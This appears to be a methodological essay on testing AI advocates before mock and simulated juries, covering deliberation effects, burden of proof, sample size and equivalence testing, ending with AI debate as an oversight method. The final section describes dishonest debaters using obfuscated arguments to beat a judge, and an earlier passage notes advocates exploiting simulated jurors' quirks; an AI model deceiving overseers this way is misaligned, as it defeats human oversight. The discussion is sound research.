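A lenient sample isn't a serious problem for a test of advocates, because it helps whoever argues for the defence, human or AI. It would be worse if students and other adults responded differently to the AI, which might happen if students were quicker to recognise a chatbot's style. In 24 of the 26 studies, the factors researchers varied, such as pretrial publicity or expert testimony, affected both groups similarly. That is encouraging, but some studies may have been too small to detect a difference, and none compared AI with human advocates. Researchers could run most trials with whoever is easy to recruit, then repeat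 some with people eligible for jury service.

There is less evidence on written summaries. Bornstein found 11 studies that compared ways of presenting a trial, but only three showed an effect on verdicts. More realistic presentation led to more guilty verdicts in two of them and fewer in the third. In one of the 11, the number of character witnesses affected verdicts when mock jurors watched the testimony on video, but not when they watched someone read out the transcript. An advocate's delivery could matter in the same way.

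Bornstein recommends starting with easy methods, then repeating the important results with more realistic methods. In *Jury Simulation Goals*, Koehler and Meixner (2014) argue that realism matters most when researchers want to describe real juries or persuade policymakers to change something. An evaluation that a court might use to decide whether to allow AI advocates would have both goals.

The lack of real consequences is harder to fix, and Bornstein left open how much it matters. It applies equally to human and AI advocates, so it can't create an AI lead on its own. But jurors who know that nothing depends on their verdict may read carelessly and give more weight to fluency or length. In cases with known answers, researchers can pay jurors for correct verdicts, as Boudreau and McCubbins paid for correct maths answers. In other cases, they could tell a randomly chosen half of the jurors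 that they will have to explain their verdict to other participants. If the AI's lead is smaller in that half, careless reading probably explains some of its lead in the other half.

### What deliberation changes

Collecting verdicts from individuals is much cheaper than bringing 12 people together to deliberate. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated and found that the verdict most jurors favoured at the start became the jury's verdict about 90 percent of the time. Counting individual votes may still misstate an advocate's advantage before a jury, because majority rule can make that advantage much larger or smaller.

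Suppose each juror has a 50 percent chance of siding with the homeowner when a human argues the case and a 60 percent chance when an AI does. Suppose also that the side with more votes on a 12-person jury's first ballot always wins, and that juries split 6–6 go either way equally often. The homeowner then wins 50 percent of jury trials with the human and 75 percent with the AI. The table shows the effect of the same 10-point advantage in stronger cases.

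| Individual votes for the homeowner, with human and with AI | Jury verdicts for the homeowner, with human and with AI | AI's advantage before a jury |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 50% and 75% | 25 points |
| 60% and 70% | 75% and 92% | 17 points |
| 70% and 80% | 92% and 99% | 7 points |
| 80% and 90% | 99% and almost 100% | 1 point |

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) explain in *Bias in Judgment* that large groups magnify small leanings for the same reason that a slightly biased coin, flipped 1,000 times, almost always lands more often on its favoured side. They also point to Bill Clinton's 6-point lead over George Bush among US voters, which became a 37-point lead in the electoral college.

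An experiment supports the prediction that juries magnify an influence in close cases and reduce it in one-sided ones. Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999), in *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries*, exposed people to prejudicial publicity about a case. The publicity influenced juries more than individual jurors in the version of the case with a moderate conviction rate, but less in the version with an extreme rate.

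The table assumes that the jurors' first votes are independent, meaning that once we know the case and the advocates, one juror's vote doesn't help us predict another's. Votes would be linked if, for instance, all 12 jurors came from a town where the roofer had a bad reputation, or if they all watched the lawyer lose her place in the same live speech. In an even case, the more closely the votes are linked, the further the jury's advantage falls from 25 points toward the 10 points for individuals.

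Averaging support across different cases before doing the calculation also breaks the assumption. Suppose the AI raises individual support for its side from 20 to 30 percent in half the cases and from 80 to 90 percent in the other half. The average rises from 50 to 60 percent, as in the table's top row. But the side's win rate before juries rises only from 50 to 54 percent, because most juries already had a clear majority. Researchers should do the calculation for each case and then average the results.

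Advocates can influence a jury more than any one juror's sympathies do, because all the jurors hear the advocates. In *Jury Verdicts*, Kerr and Huang (1986) calculated that a characteristic of one juror explains less than 5 percent as much of the variation in a 12-person jury's verdicts as it does in that juror's own verdicts. When all the jurors share the characteristic, it generally predicts the jury's verdict better than an individual juror's.

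MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, found that in criminal cases, jurors who favour acquittal have more influence than an equally large group that favours conviction. The effect was about as large among students as among other members of the community. Devine and colleagues report that in the 12 earlier studies MacCoun and Kerr combined, a two-thirds majority for conviction got its verdict 67 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a two-thirds majority for acquittal.

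Devine and colleagues also pooled the results of many studies by the jurors' initial split. Of the six-person juries that began evenly split, 15 percent convicted, 52 percent acquitted and 33 percent reached no verdict. We can use their figures for every possible split to redo the calculation for a criminal case. If each juror has a 50 percent chance of favouring conviction, the jury convicts about 25 percent of the time, acquits 50 percent of the time and hangs the rest of the time. If an AI prosecutor raises each juror's chance to 60 percent, the conviction rate rises to about 39 percent. Under simple majority rule, it would have risen from 50 to 68 percent.

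Real juries may be less lenient than mock juries. Devine and colleagues cite a field study in which 71 percent of 24 evenly split juries convicted, and Kalven and Zeisel's interviews, in which half of 10 such juries did. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argue that the way some field studies coded their data hid the asymmetry. When they corrected three of these studies, real juries also leaned towards acquittal, though less than mock juries did. Mock juries therefore show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

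Discussion can also create effects that individual verdicts don't predict. In *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, MacCoun (1990) found that a defendant's physical attractiveness influenced mock jurors only after they had deliberated. In *Accentuation of Bias in Jury Decision-Making*, 66 three-person groups heard the prosecution's evidence either as a story or witness by witness. The order affected verdicts more after the groups had talked.

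An AI that makes many points might benefit when jurors discuss the case. Devine and colleagues describe an experiment in which some members of the majority had to argue for the opposite verdict. Whether jurors changed their minds depended on how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not on how many people had favoured it at first. A speech with 30 claims could give its supporters more to repeat in the jury room, but it could also give the other jurors more mistakes to find. Devine and colleagues conclude that juries are fairly good at catching members' factual errors. They are much worse at understanding the judge's instructions on the law.

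A reasonable compromise is to use individuals for most comparisons and add deliberating juries in some of the close cases, where majority rule should make the most difference. Half of those juries could vote privately before they talk, so researchers can compare the result with the calculation. The others should deliberate without voting first, in case an early vote makes people reluctant to change their minds.

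### How the burden of proof makes the sides unequal

In a civil case such as the roofing dispute, the homeowner generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Dhami et al. note in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* that theorists have put this at about 90 percent certainty, based on the principle that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person.

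The standard of proof determines which jurors an advocate needs to persuade. Suppose an AI makes every juror 10 points more certain that its side's accusation is true. In a civil case, it wins over only the jurors who were between 40 and 50 percent certain. In a criminal case, it wins over only those who were between 80 and 90 percent certain. The same persuasive skill could produce very different win rates, depending on how many jurors start just below each threshold.

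The rules of a criminal trial favour the defence, so a defence lawyer who wins 60 percent of trials has not necessarily argued better than the prosecutor. If the AI and the human swap sides, this bias cancels out of the average, as does the strength of the case. But the bias is another reason to report the AI's advantage for each side as well as the average.

The burden of proof also complicates cases with known answers. A juror who thinks the defendant is 70 percent likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, even if the defendant did it. Counting that vote as a mistake would treat a juror who followed the rules as one who misjudged the evidence. To measure the truth advantage, researchers should ask whoever decides which side's account is more likely to be true.

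Jurors may not apply these standards as the law intends. In the survey that Eisenberg and colleagues cited, jurors wanted almost the same certainty in civil and criminal cases. The Legal Watchdog (2018), a blog by one of the researchers involved, reports an experiment in which mock jurors given "reasonable doubt" without a definition did not convict at a significantly different rate from those given either of two lower standards.

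The standard of proof may matter more once jurors start talking. When MacCoun and Kerr's four-person groups began with a 2–2 split, they leaned towards acquittal under the reasonable doubt standard but not under the civil one. People who privately wrote arguments for both verdicts, instead of deliberating, did not become more lenient. Deliberation may have this effect because a juror who favours acquittal can tell the others that a single reasonable doubt is enough. A test that uses only individuals could therefore underestimate how much the criminal standard helps the defence.

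### Verdicts, probabilities, damages and opinions

A verdict is the best main measure because it determines whether the client wins or loses. But it misses any persuasion that doesn't change a vote. Devine and colleagues suggest that some biases may show up less in verdicts than in graded measures, such as damages or the length of a sentence.

Asking jurors how likely the defendant is to be guilty, from 0 to 100 percent, can detect smaller effects than asking for a verdict, but each answer can influence the other. A juror who has just answered "70 percent" may feel obliged to convict, and one who has just convicted may give a higher number to justify the verdict. As with questions about emotion, researchers can avoid both problems by putting the two questions to different jurors.

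Damages matter to clients in civil cases, but average awards can mislead. Suppose 50 of 100 jurors side with the homeowner when a human argues the case, and they award $10,000 each. With an AI, 60 do, but the 10 extra jurors have doubts and award only $4,000 each. The average award falls to $9,000, which makes the AI look worse. If we count each verdict for the roofer as an award of zero, the average rises from $5,000 to $5,400. Researchers should report this second figure because it includes the cases the homeowner loses.

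A few extreme jurors can also raise the average without affecting what a jury would award. Suppose six jurors prefer awards of $4,000, $5,000, $6,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000, and a moving speech persuades the last two to ask for $20,000 and $40,000. The average rises from $6,500 to $13,500, but the median stays at $6,000. Devine and colleagues report that the median of jurors' preferences before deliberation predicts the jury's award better than the average does. They also cite a study that found a correlation of 0.44 between the award the foreperson wanted before deliberation and the jury's final award, so it may matter which juror the advocate persuades.

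Measuring changes in jurors' opinions is mainly useful for comparing a contested evaluation with studies of AI in conversation. Asking jurors to rate the case before the speeches could make them want to defend their first rating. Researchers can avoid this by asking each juror only once, with one random group rating the case after reading only the evidence and another after reading the evidence and both speeches. The difference between the groups' average ratings estimates the average change.

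### Language models as jurors

Simulated jurors could save researchers a lot of money, because a language model can read thousands of trials in a day. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested how such jurors respond to a defendant's statement. The study introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 disputed criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer checked. Each case came in two versions, with the same evidence but defendants from different backgrounds. Each defendant had a statement of about 15 sentences that asked for sympathy, justified the act or expressed remorse.

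Twenty language models each played 12 jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The models chose a verdict from a list of charges, with and without the defendant's statement, making 432,000 decisions in total. Wu scored each verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crimes.

The statement left between 68 and 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. On average, it led to milder verdicts from five models and harsher ones from 15. It lowered the score by 0.55 points with Gemini 3 Flash and raised it by 0.59 with Qwen3. A lawyer testing a client's statement could therefore get opposite advice from these two models.

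Some verdicts may have changed only because the models are inconsistent. GPT-5.4's verdicts became milder in 8.3 percent of comparisons and harsher in 8.8 percent, roughly what we would expect if the statement had no effect and the model sometimes changed its answer at random. Running the same prompt twice would show how often that happens, as with Suttle and Lillis's tests of persuadability.

Simulated conservatives gave harsher verdicts than simulated liberals, and most models were more lenient when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. Wu sees this as similar to findings on human jurors. But the prompt included a statement that the jurors' background might affect their decision, which could have exaggerated the effect. Personal characteristics generally predict human jurors' verdicts rather poorly. Bornstein cites a study that used a hypothetical murder trial, where nine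 demographic characteristics together explained only 8 percent of the variation. The prompt also included an instruction to pay particular attention to the defendant's speech, which a real juror might ignore.

Wu compared the models with 12 American lay people, who judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the defendant's statement. Their verdicts became milder 13 percent of the time and harsher 17 percent of the time, with an average shift of 0.29 points harsher. On the same cases, 16 of the 20 models also became harsher on average. But the models' average shifts ranged from 0.50 points milder to 0.92 harsher, and a model could match the human average while differing from people on which defendants benefited from their statements. Nearly all the participants described themselves as politically moderate, so the comparison couldn't test whether the simulated conservatives and liberals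 were realistic. Wu presents the comparison as support for the view that models and people are similar, not as a representative benchmark.

JuryBench also leaves out most of what happens in a contested trial. No lawyers argue the case, nobody cross-examines the defendant and the jurors don't deliberate. One model wrote all the statements, so the results can't show whether simulated jurors respond to a better advocate the way people do.

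### Checking simulated jurors against people

Before simulated jurors replace people in an evaluation of AI advocates, both groups should decide the same contested transcripts. An AI should argue one side in some transcripts and a human should argue that side in others, with the case and the opponent held fixed. The two groups must reach similar verdicts, and better advocacy must raise a side's win rate by the same amount in both, as these invented win rates for the homeowner illustrate.

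| Homeowner's advocate | Human jurors | Simulated jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 46% |
| AI | 54% | 62% |
| AI's advantage | 4 points | 16 points |

The simulated jurors make the AI's advantage four times too large, even though they come within 8 points of the human jurors in both rows. An error like this is plausible, because the model judges in Suttle and Lillis's study consistently ranked GPT-4o last among the advocates, while neither of the two law graduates did.

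Researchers should make the same comparison for each influence they plan to study. If a reply from the opponent lowers the AI's lead by 7 points with human jurors, it should lower it by about as much with simulated ones. The simulated jurors should also respond much as human jurors do to speaking order, length and emotional appeals, in both close and one-sided cases. Researchers can use some cases to choose the model and write its instructions, but they need to test the final version on others. Otherwise, they may pick a model that fits the first cases by luck.

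Human jurors disagree with each other, so no model will match them perfectly. Researchers can find out how close a match is realistic by randomly splitting the jurors in half and checking how well one half's results predict the other's. If the AI's advantage differs by 3 points between the halves, a 3-point difference between people and models is no cause for concern.

Adding more simulated jurors won't correct a mistake they all share. Twelve characters played by the same model may all miss the same weakness in an argument, so their votes aren't independent, as the jury calculation requires. A thousand verdicts from that model can give a very precise estimate of how it responds, but people may respond differently.

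The check can also go out of date. If developers train an advocate to win before simulated jurors, it may learn to exploit quirks in the model that people don't share. Researchers should repeat the comparison with people whenever they change the advocate or the model that plays the jurors. They can still use simulated jurors to find confusing instructions or choose which cases to pretest, as long as the final estimate comes from people.

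If a language model will decide the real disputes, as in an online arbitration service, researchers should test advocates with that model as the judge, using the same instructions it will have in practice. If a human reviews the model's decisions, the evaluation should include that reviewer, who may reject an argument that the model accepted.

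## Setting the sample size and reading the result: a worked evaluation

A hypothetical legal aid charity represents people in small civil disputes like the roofing case. It wants to know whether an AI would win more of these disputes than the lawyers it hires now.

The researchers collect 48 cases and recruit 48 lawyers, randomly assigning 24 to be human advocates and 24 to be opponents. Each case goes through four written trials. The AI argues for the plaintiff in one trial and a human advocate does so in another, both against the same opponent. In the other two, the AI and a human advocate each argue for the defendant, against a different opponent. An opponent may do better the second time, so the researchers randomly choose whether the AI or the human goes first.

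This makes 192 trials, 96 with the AI and 96 with a human advocate in its place. Ten mock jurors read each trial and vote without discussing it, for a total of 1,920 jurors. Each juror reads only one trial, so one case can't influence the juror's verdict in the next. Carro and colleagues did the same with their human judges.

The researchers chose these numbers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point lead, such as 55 percent of the votes to 45 percent.

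### Jurors who read the same trial

If all the votes were independent, 388 jurors reading the AI's trials and 388 reading the human advocates' trials would be enough. But jurors who read the same trial read the same speeches. If the AI gives an excellent answer about the storm in one trial, all ten of its jurors become more likely to side with the AI, so the tenth vote adds less information than the first.

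The design effect is the number of times more jurors the researchers need because of this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of jurors per trial and r is the correlation between the votes of two jurors who read the same trial. If r is 0, they agree no more often than jurors who read different trials. If r is 1, they always agree, so adding jurors to a trial gives no more information.

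If an advocate wins half the votes on average, a correlation of just 0.05 means that the advocate's expected share varies between trials with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The table shows how many jurors and trials each group needs when r is 0.05.

| Jurors per trial | Design effect | Jurors per group | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 388 | 388 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 563 | 57 |
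| 20 | 1.95 | 757 | 38 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 1,340 | 27 |

With 50 jurors per trial instead of 10, the researchers need more than twice as many jurors in total but fewer than half as many trials. Large groups therefore make sense only if jurors are cheap and new speeches are expensive.

Adding jurors can't make up for having too few trials. However many jurors read each trial, the group's effective sample size never exceeds the number of trials divided by r. Fifteen trials with a correlation of 0.05 are equivalent to at most 300 independent jurors, fewer than the 388 needed. Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clinics to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* gives an example with 15 clinics or similar groups per treatment and a correlation of 0.05. The chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent then never exceeds about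 62 percent, even with unlimited patients.

Jury studies have found very different correlations between jurors in the same group. Lovis-McMahon (2015), in *Multilevel Potential Outcome Models for Causal Inference in Jury Research*, reanalysed a mock trial with 120 six-person juries and found a correlation of 0.045 for a score that combined each juror's verdict and confidence. In another study, with 320 jurors in 60 groups, the correlation for guilty verdicts was 0.38. Lovis-McMahon calculated that if the correlation was also 0.38 for the jurors' ratings of guilt, the 320 jurors provided only as much information as about 121 independent jurors.

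Half the groups in the second study had deliberated, which probably made their members agree more. With a correlation of 0.38 and ten jurors per trial, the charity's researchers would need 172 trials per group instead of 57. They should therefore estimate the correlation in a small pilot that uses the same procedure as the main evaluation.

### Cases and advocates are samples too

The charity wants to know about its future clients, whose cases won't be among the 48. If the AI is good at disputes about roofs and bad at disputes about cars, its lead will depend on how many of each the researchers picked.

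Adding jurors makes this problem worse. With enough jurors, the researchers could be almost certain that the AI leads in these 48 cases, even if it has no lead in such disputes generally. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that when an analysis ignores the sampling of materials, the false positive rate can approach 100 percent as the number of participants grows. To prevent this, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends analyzing the materials as a sample, as researchers already do with participants.

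AI evaluations have the same problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, which is less certain. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

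This limits what some of the earlier studies can show. Suttle and Lillis based their significance tests on the number of trials, although all the trials came from 15 appeals. Their findings are solid for those appeals but less certain for others. Hackenburg and colleagues also treated their ten policy issues as a fixed set. The AI systems led on all ten, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, so the lead probably extends to similar issues, but its average size might differ.

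Human advocates are a sample for the same reason. If one lawyer represented all humans, the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI beat lawyers in general or just that one. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, make this point about experiments that use a single example of a category. One AI model is enough here because the charity would use the same model that the researchers tested. A claim about AI advocates in general would require several models.

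Suppose the AI's true lead has a standard deviation of 10 points across cases, and the human advocates' win rates have a standard deviation of 8 points. The table shows the margin of error for the AI's average lead as the researchers allow for each source of uncertainty.

| What the researchers allow for | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Chance differences between 1,920 independent jurors | 4.5 points |
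| Also, jurors who read the same trial tend to agree | 5.4 points |
| Also, the AI's lead varies between cases | 6.1 points |
| Also, human advocates vary in skill | 6.9 points |

The researchers therefore run 96 trials per group instead of 57, which gives them a margin of 6.9 points and about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point lead. Recruiting 1,000 jurors per trial instead of ten would take 192,000 people and reduce the margin only to about 5.3 points. *Power contours* (2019) describes the same limit in psychology experiments, where a small set of materials restricts what even an infinite number of participants can reveal.

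### A model of the votes

The researchers can estimate all these influences together with a mixed logistic model. It extends the log-odds model used earlier for skill and truth:

logit P = μ + d·A + S·(b + c) + k·F + A·g + u − v + w

P is the probability that a juror votes for the side argued by the AI or by the human advocate in its place. The table explains the other terms.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
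| μ | How well an average human advocate does against an average opponent |
| d·A | The AI's gain over an average human advocate. A is 1 for the AI and 0 for a human |
| S·(b + c) | The effect of the side. S is +1 for the plaintiff and −1 for the defendant, b is how far the cases favour plaintiffs on average, and c is how far this case differs from that average |
| k·F | The effect of speaking order. F is +1 for speaking first and −1 for speaking second |
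| A·g | How much larger or smaller the AI's gain is in this case than on average |
| u | How much better or worse this human advocate is than the average one (0 for the AI) |
| v | How much better or worse this opponent is than the average one |
| w | Anything else about this trial that affects all its jurors |

The model is called mixed because it estimates a single value for each of μ, d, b and k, but treats c, g, u, v and w as random draws from wider populations of cases, lawyers and trials and estimates how much they vary. Without w, the model would treat jurors who read the same trial as independent, and without g it would treat the 48 cases as the only cases of interest.

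The side and order terms are necessary even when the cases look balanced. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, a jury of AI models decided for the opposing side in 71.7 percent of 60 debates, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics. The charity's researchers have the plaintiff's advocate speak first in half the trials so that they can separate the effect of side from the effect of order.

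Research on persuasion and debate already uses similar models. Hackenburg and colleagues modeled changes in opinion with random terms for the persuader and the listener. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a mixed logistic model to test whether the effect of a debate depended on what its human judges already believed.

The charity needs an answer in percentage points, so the researchers have to convert d. They use the fitted model to predict each case's result twice, once with the AI and once with an average human advocate, and average the differences. They can also add a term that lets d differ between plaintiffs and defendants.

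Models with this many terms can be unreliable in small studies. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites a simulation in which even a simple mixed logistic model needed at least 50 groups with 50 observations each. The charity's evaluation has 48 cases with 40 jurors each, and only 24 human advocates.

The researchers should therefore check the result with a simpler method. For each case, they subtract the human advocates' share of the votes from the AI's, then average the 48 differences and calculate the margin of error for that average. This method accounts for agreement within trials and variation between cases, but not for each lawyer appearing in several cases. If the two methods give very different answers, the researchers should find out why before trusting either.

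### What to decide before the first trial

Researchers who make choices after seeing the votes can end up with the result they hoped for, even without meaning to. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting any data, prevents most of this. The table shows what the charity's researchers might preregister.

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Human advocates | Lawyers who have argued at least 20 similar cases, divided at random into advocates and opponents |
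| Pay | £60 an hour, plus a bonus for each juror who votes for their side |
| Preparation | Three hours with the case file |
| Humans' use of AI | None |
| The AI's tools | One named version of a model with the case file, fixed instructions and no web search. Its first speech counts |
| Length | At most 600 words for the opening and 300 for the reply |
| Exclusions | Jurors who fail an attention check before they read any speeches |
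| Main comparison | The share of jurors who vote for the AI's side minus the share who vote for the human advocate's, averaged over plaintiffs and defendants |
| Smallest lead that matters | 5 points |

What a lead would mean depends on who the human advocates are and the conditions they work under. Beating a bored volunteer is much easier than beating a lawyer with time to prepare and money at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary online workers £12 an hour and professional canvassers £140, with cash prizes for the best performers in both groups. They also disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone pasting in text from an AI. But if the charity's lawyers normally draft with AI, banning it would make the comparison less useful, so a second group of lawyers should be free to use it.

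The charity's researchers also have to enforce the length limit. When Hackenburg and colleagues told AI models how long their messages should be, some went over and others fell short, so they adjusted the instructions every day until the average length matched the debaters'. That worked for comparing averages, but a court's page limit applies to every document, so the charity's researchers use software that rejects any speech over the limit.

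Excluding jurors after they have read a speech can bias the result. If the AI's speeches are tedious and the jurors who dislike them give up, the remaining jurors will make the AI look better than it is. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, participants who had talked to a human were more likely to drop out than those who had talked to an AI. The researchers checked that this could not explain the AI systems' lead. The charity's researchers should run a similar check and report how many jurors left each group.

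*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* left ties out of its win rates but counted each tie as half a win in its overall ratings. Both methods are reasonable, but they can give different results, so researchers should choose one in advance if their jurors can abstain or their juries can hang.

Some jury researchers multiply the verdict by the juror's confidence to get a more detailed score. Lovis-McMahon argues that this only appears to add precision. Complete confidence was the most common rating in the data, so the scores clustered at the two extremes, and standard methods overstated how certain the results were. The verdict alone is a safer main measure.

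### Reading a clear lead

Suppose the AI's side wins 58 percent of the votes and the human advocate's side wins 49 percent. The AI leads by 9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 16.

The charity can conclude that this model would probably win more votes than lawyers like these in similar cases under the same rules. It can't be sure the lead is large enough to matter, because the researchers set that threshold at 5 points and the true lead could be 2. If they had treated all the jurors as independent, the interval would have run from 4.5 to 13.5 points, which would have made them too confident in the result.

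Small evaluations leave much more room for error. Roush and colleagues' debating system won 17 of its 20 rounds. Even if we treat those rounds as independent, the system's true win rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent.

### When the AI and the humans seem equal

Now suppose the AI leads by only 1 point, with an interval from −6 to 8. This result is compatible with the AI being 6 points worse than the lawyers or 8 points better, and the charity would want to know about an 8-point lead. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI is as good as the lawyers.

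Researchers sometimes blur this distinction in published work. Carro and colleagues tested whether reading a debate helped human judges answer a related question, and accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. After a consultancy, accuracy on the question discussed fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Both changes had a P value of 1.0, but the paper describes the first as a benefit that transferred and the second as a failure to improve. Neither test shows whether there was a benefit.

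An equivalence test can show that two advocates are close enough to treat as equal. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a method that uses two one-sided tests. The researchers first decide how small a difference has to be before they can ignore it. They then test whether they can rule out that the AI is at least that much worse, and whether they can rule out that it is at least that much better. With a limit of 5 points, the AI passes if both of these are true:

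(L + 5) / SE > 1.645

(5 − L) / SE > 1.645

L is the AI's measured lead in points, and SE is the standard error of that lead, about half the margin of error. An easier way to apply the test is to calculate a 90 percent confidence interval and check that it lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90 percent because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent chance of error.

In the charity's evaluation, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a 1-point lead has a 90 percent interval from −4.8 to 6.8, which fails the test because it extends above 5. Even a measured lead of 0 would fail, because the interval would run from −5.8 to 5.8. An evaluation of this size can detect a large lead, but it is too small to show equality to within 5 points.

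To have an 80 percent chance of passing if the AI and the lawyers really are equal, the researchers would need a standard error of about 1.7 points. That would take roughly four times as many of everything, or about 200 cases, 800 trials, 8,000 jurors and 200 lawyers. A 1-point lead would then have a 90 percent interval from −1.8 to 3.8, so the charity could choose between the AI and the lawyers on cost.

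The conclusion depends as much on the choice of limit as on the data. Hackenburg and colleagues found a tie between coached debaters and slowed AI systems, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from −1.7 to 1.6 points. The 90 percent interval is about 1.4 points either way. The result would pass with a limit of 2 points but fail with a limit of 1, so anyone who picked the limit after seeing the result could reach either conclusion.

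A good limit reflects what people would notice or act on. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where researchers ignore differences below 9 points on a 100-point scale because patients begin to feel slightly better at 9 points. The charity might choose 5 points because a smaller gain wouldn't justify retraining its staff.

A lead can also be real but too small to matter. If the AI led by 2.5 points with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 to 4.5, the researchers could rule out both a lead of zero and a lead of 5 points. *That's just like, your opinion, man* explains that an effect can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test.

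### What different patterns would mean

The charity might also pay for extra trials in which opponents don't reply or speeches have no length limit. It could add puzzles with known answers to compare how the AI does when arguing the true side and the false side. The table shows which claim each pattern of results would support.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The AI leads with replies and equal word limits | The AI argues better than these lawyers in this format |
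| The AI leads only when the opponent can't reply | Its advantage depends on points that an opponent can answer |
| The AI leads only without length limits | It wins by saying more, so a page limit would remove its advantage |
| The AI leads only in close cases | It helps clients whose cases could go either way, but not those with very strong or very weak cases |
| The AI gains as much on false sides as on true ones | Its skill helps whichever side it argues, including the wrong one |
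| The AI gains only on true sides | It is better at showing jurors the truth, or it argues badly for things it believes are false |
| The AI leads only against weaker opponents | Clients who face a strong lawyer shouldn't expect to gain |
| No clear lead, and a wide interval | None, because the evaluation was too small |
| A 90 percent interval within the chosen limit | The AI and the lawyers are equal for practical purposes in this format |

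Researchers should compare gains on close cases and false sides in log odds as well as percentage points, because the same skill adds fewer percentage points in one-sided cases.

If the AI's lead is statistically significant only with replies or only without them, replies may still have made no difference. Suppose the AI leads by 12 points without replies and by 5 points with them, each with a margin of error of 6.9 points. Only the first lead is statistically significant. But the difference between the two leads is 7 points, which is within its margin of error of about 9.7 points if the two sets of trials are independent.

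To claim that the AI leads only without replies, the researchers would have to show that its lead differs between trials with and without replies, and that its lead with replies is close to zero. Showing that a lead is close to zero requires an equivalence test. Using the same cases and lawyers in both sets of trials would make the comparison more precise, because some of the chance variation would cancel out.

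Testing many patterns also produces false alarms. If nothing affected the AI's lead and the researchers ran eight independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, they would have about a one in three chance of at least one significant result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The charity's researchers could do the same for their secondary comparisons, or test any surprising pattern in a new evaluation with different cases.

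## What the measurements mean for AI debate as a method of oversight

Someone who uses debate to check the work of AI systems wants the right answer to win, whoever argues for it, whereas a client wants their own advocate to win. Irving and colleagues argued that a debate between two AI systems could make the right answer win even if the judge knows far less than either system. Their argument has three premises: the debaters are evenly matched, a lie is harder to defend than to refute, and the judge's mistakes do not favour falsehood.

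### The argument for debate

Matching the debaters' skill is the easiest part, because developers can have two copies of the same model argue against each other. Without a match, a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Speaking order could still give one copy an edge, so Irving and colleagues suggest having both speak at once or running each debate in both orders.

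Counting prime numbers, an example from their paper, shows why refuting a lie might be easier than defending it. Suppose an AI system claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. The judge asks the system how many primes are in each half of the range. The two answers have to add up to 80,000, so at least one must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The system then splits that half in the same way. After at most 20 splits, only one number remains, and the system's claim about it is false. The judge has done about 20 sums and checked one number instead of a million.

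Irving and colleagues generalise this using the theory of computation. Let q be the question and H a judge who can carry out only quick checks. The first debater can win if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

A debater has a winning strategy if it can make an opening statement and then answer any reply the opponent gives, and so on until the judge accepts its answer. A judge who sees only an answer and its justification can confirm solutions to problems in the class NP, whose solutions have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same kind of judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. One such problem is working out who would win a board game of limited length if both sides played perfectly.

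The opponent in the prime number example has to know which half is wrong, but real debaters may not. A dishonest debater may be able to make a long argument in which neither side can find the faulty step, even if both know there is one. In that case, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can only guess where the mistake is. If the argument has 200 steps and one mistake, a single guess will find it half a percent of the time. Researchers noticed these "obfuscated arguments" in human debates about physics puzzles. Michael and colleagues did not find them a significant problem in their debates about short stories, but harder questions might allow more of them.

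Random mistakes by the judge do less harm than consistent ones. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in 20 percent of debates, telling the truth is still the best way to win, but if the judge believes a popular myth, a debater can win by defending it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that only experiments can show whether human judges are good enough.

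"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When two AI debaters claimed that the image showed different digits and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the truthful debater won 88.9 percent of the time. That rate fell to 74.4 percent when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit at the start and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

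### Whether the truth keeps winning as debaters improve

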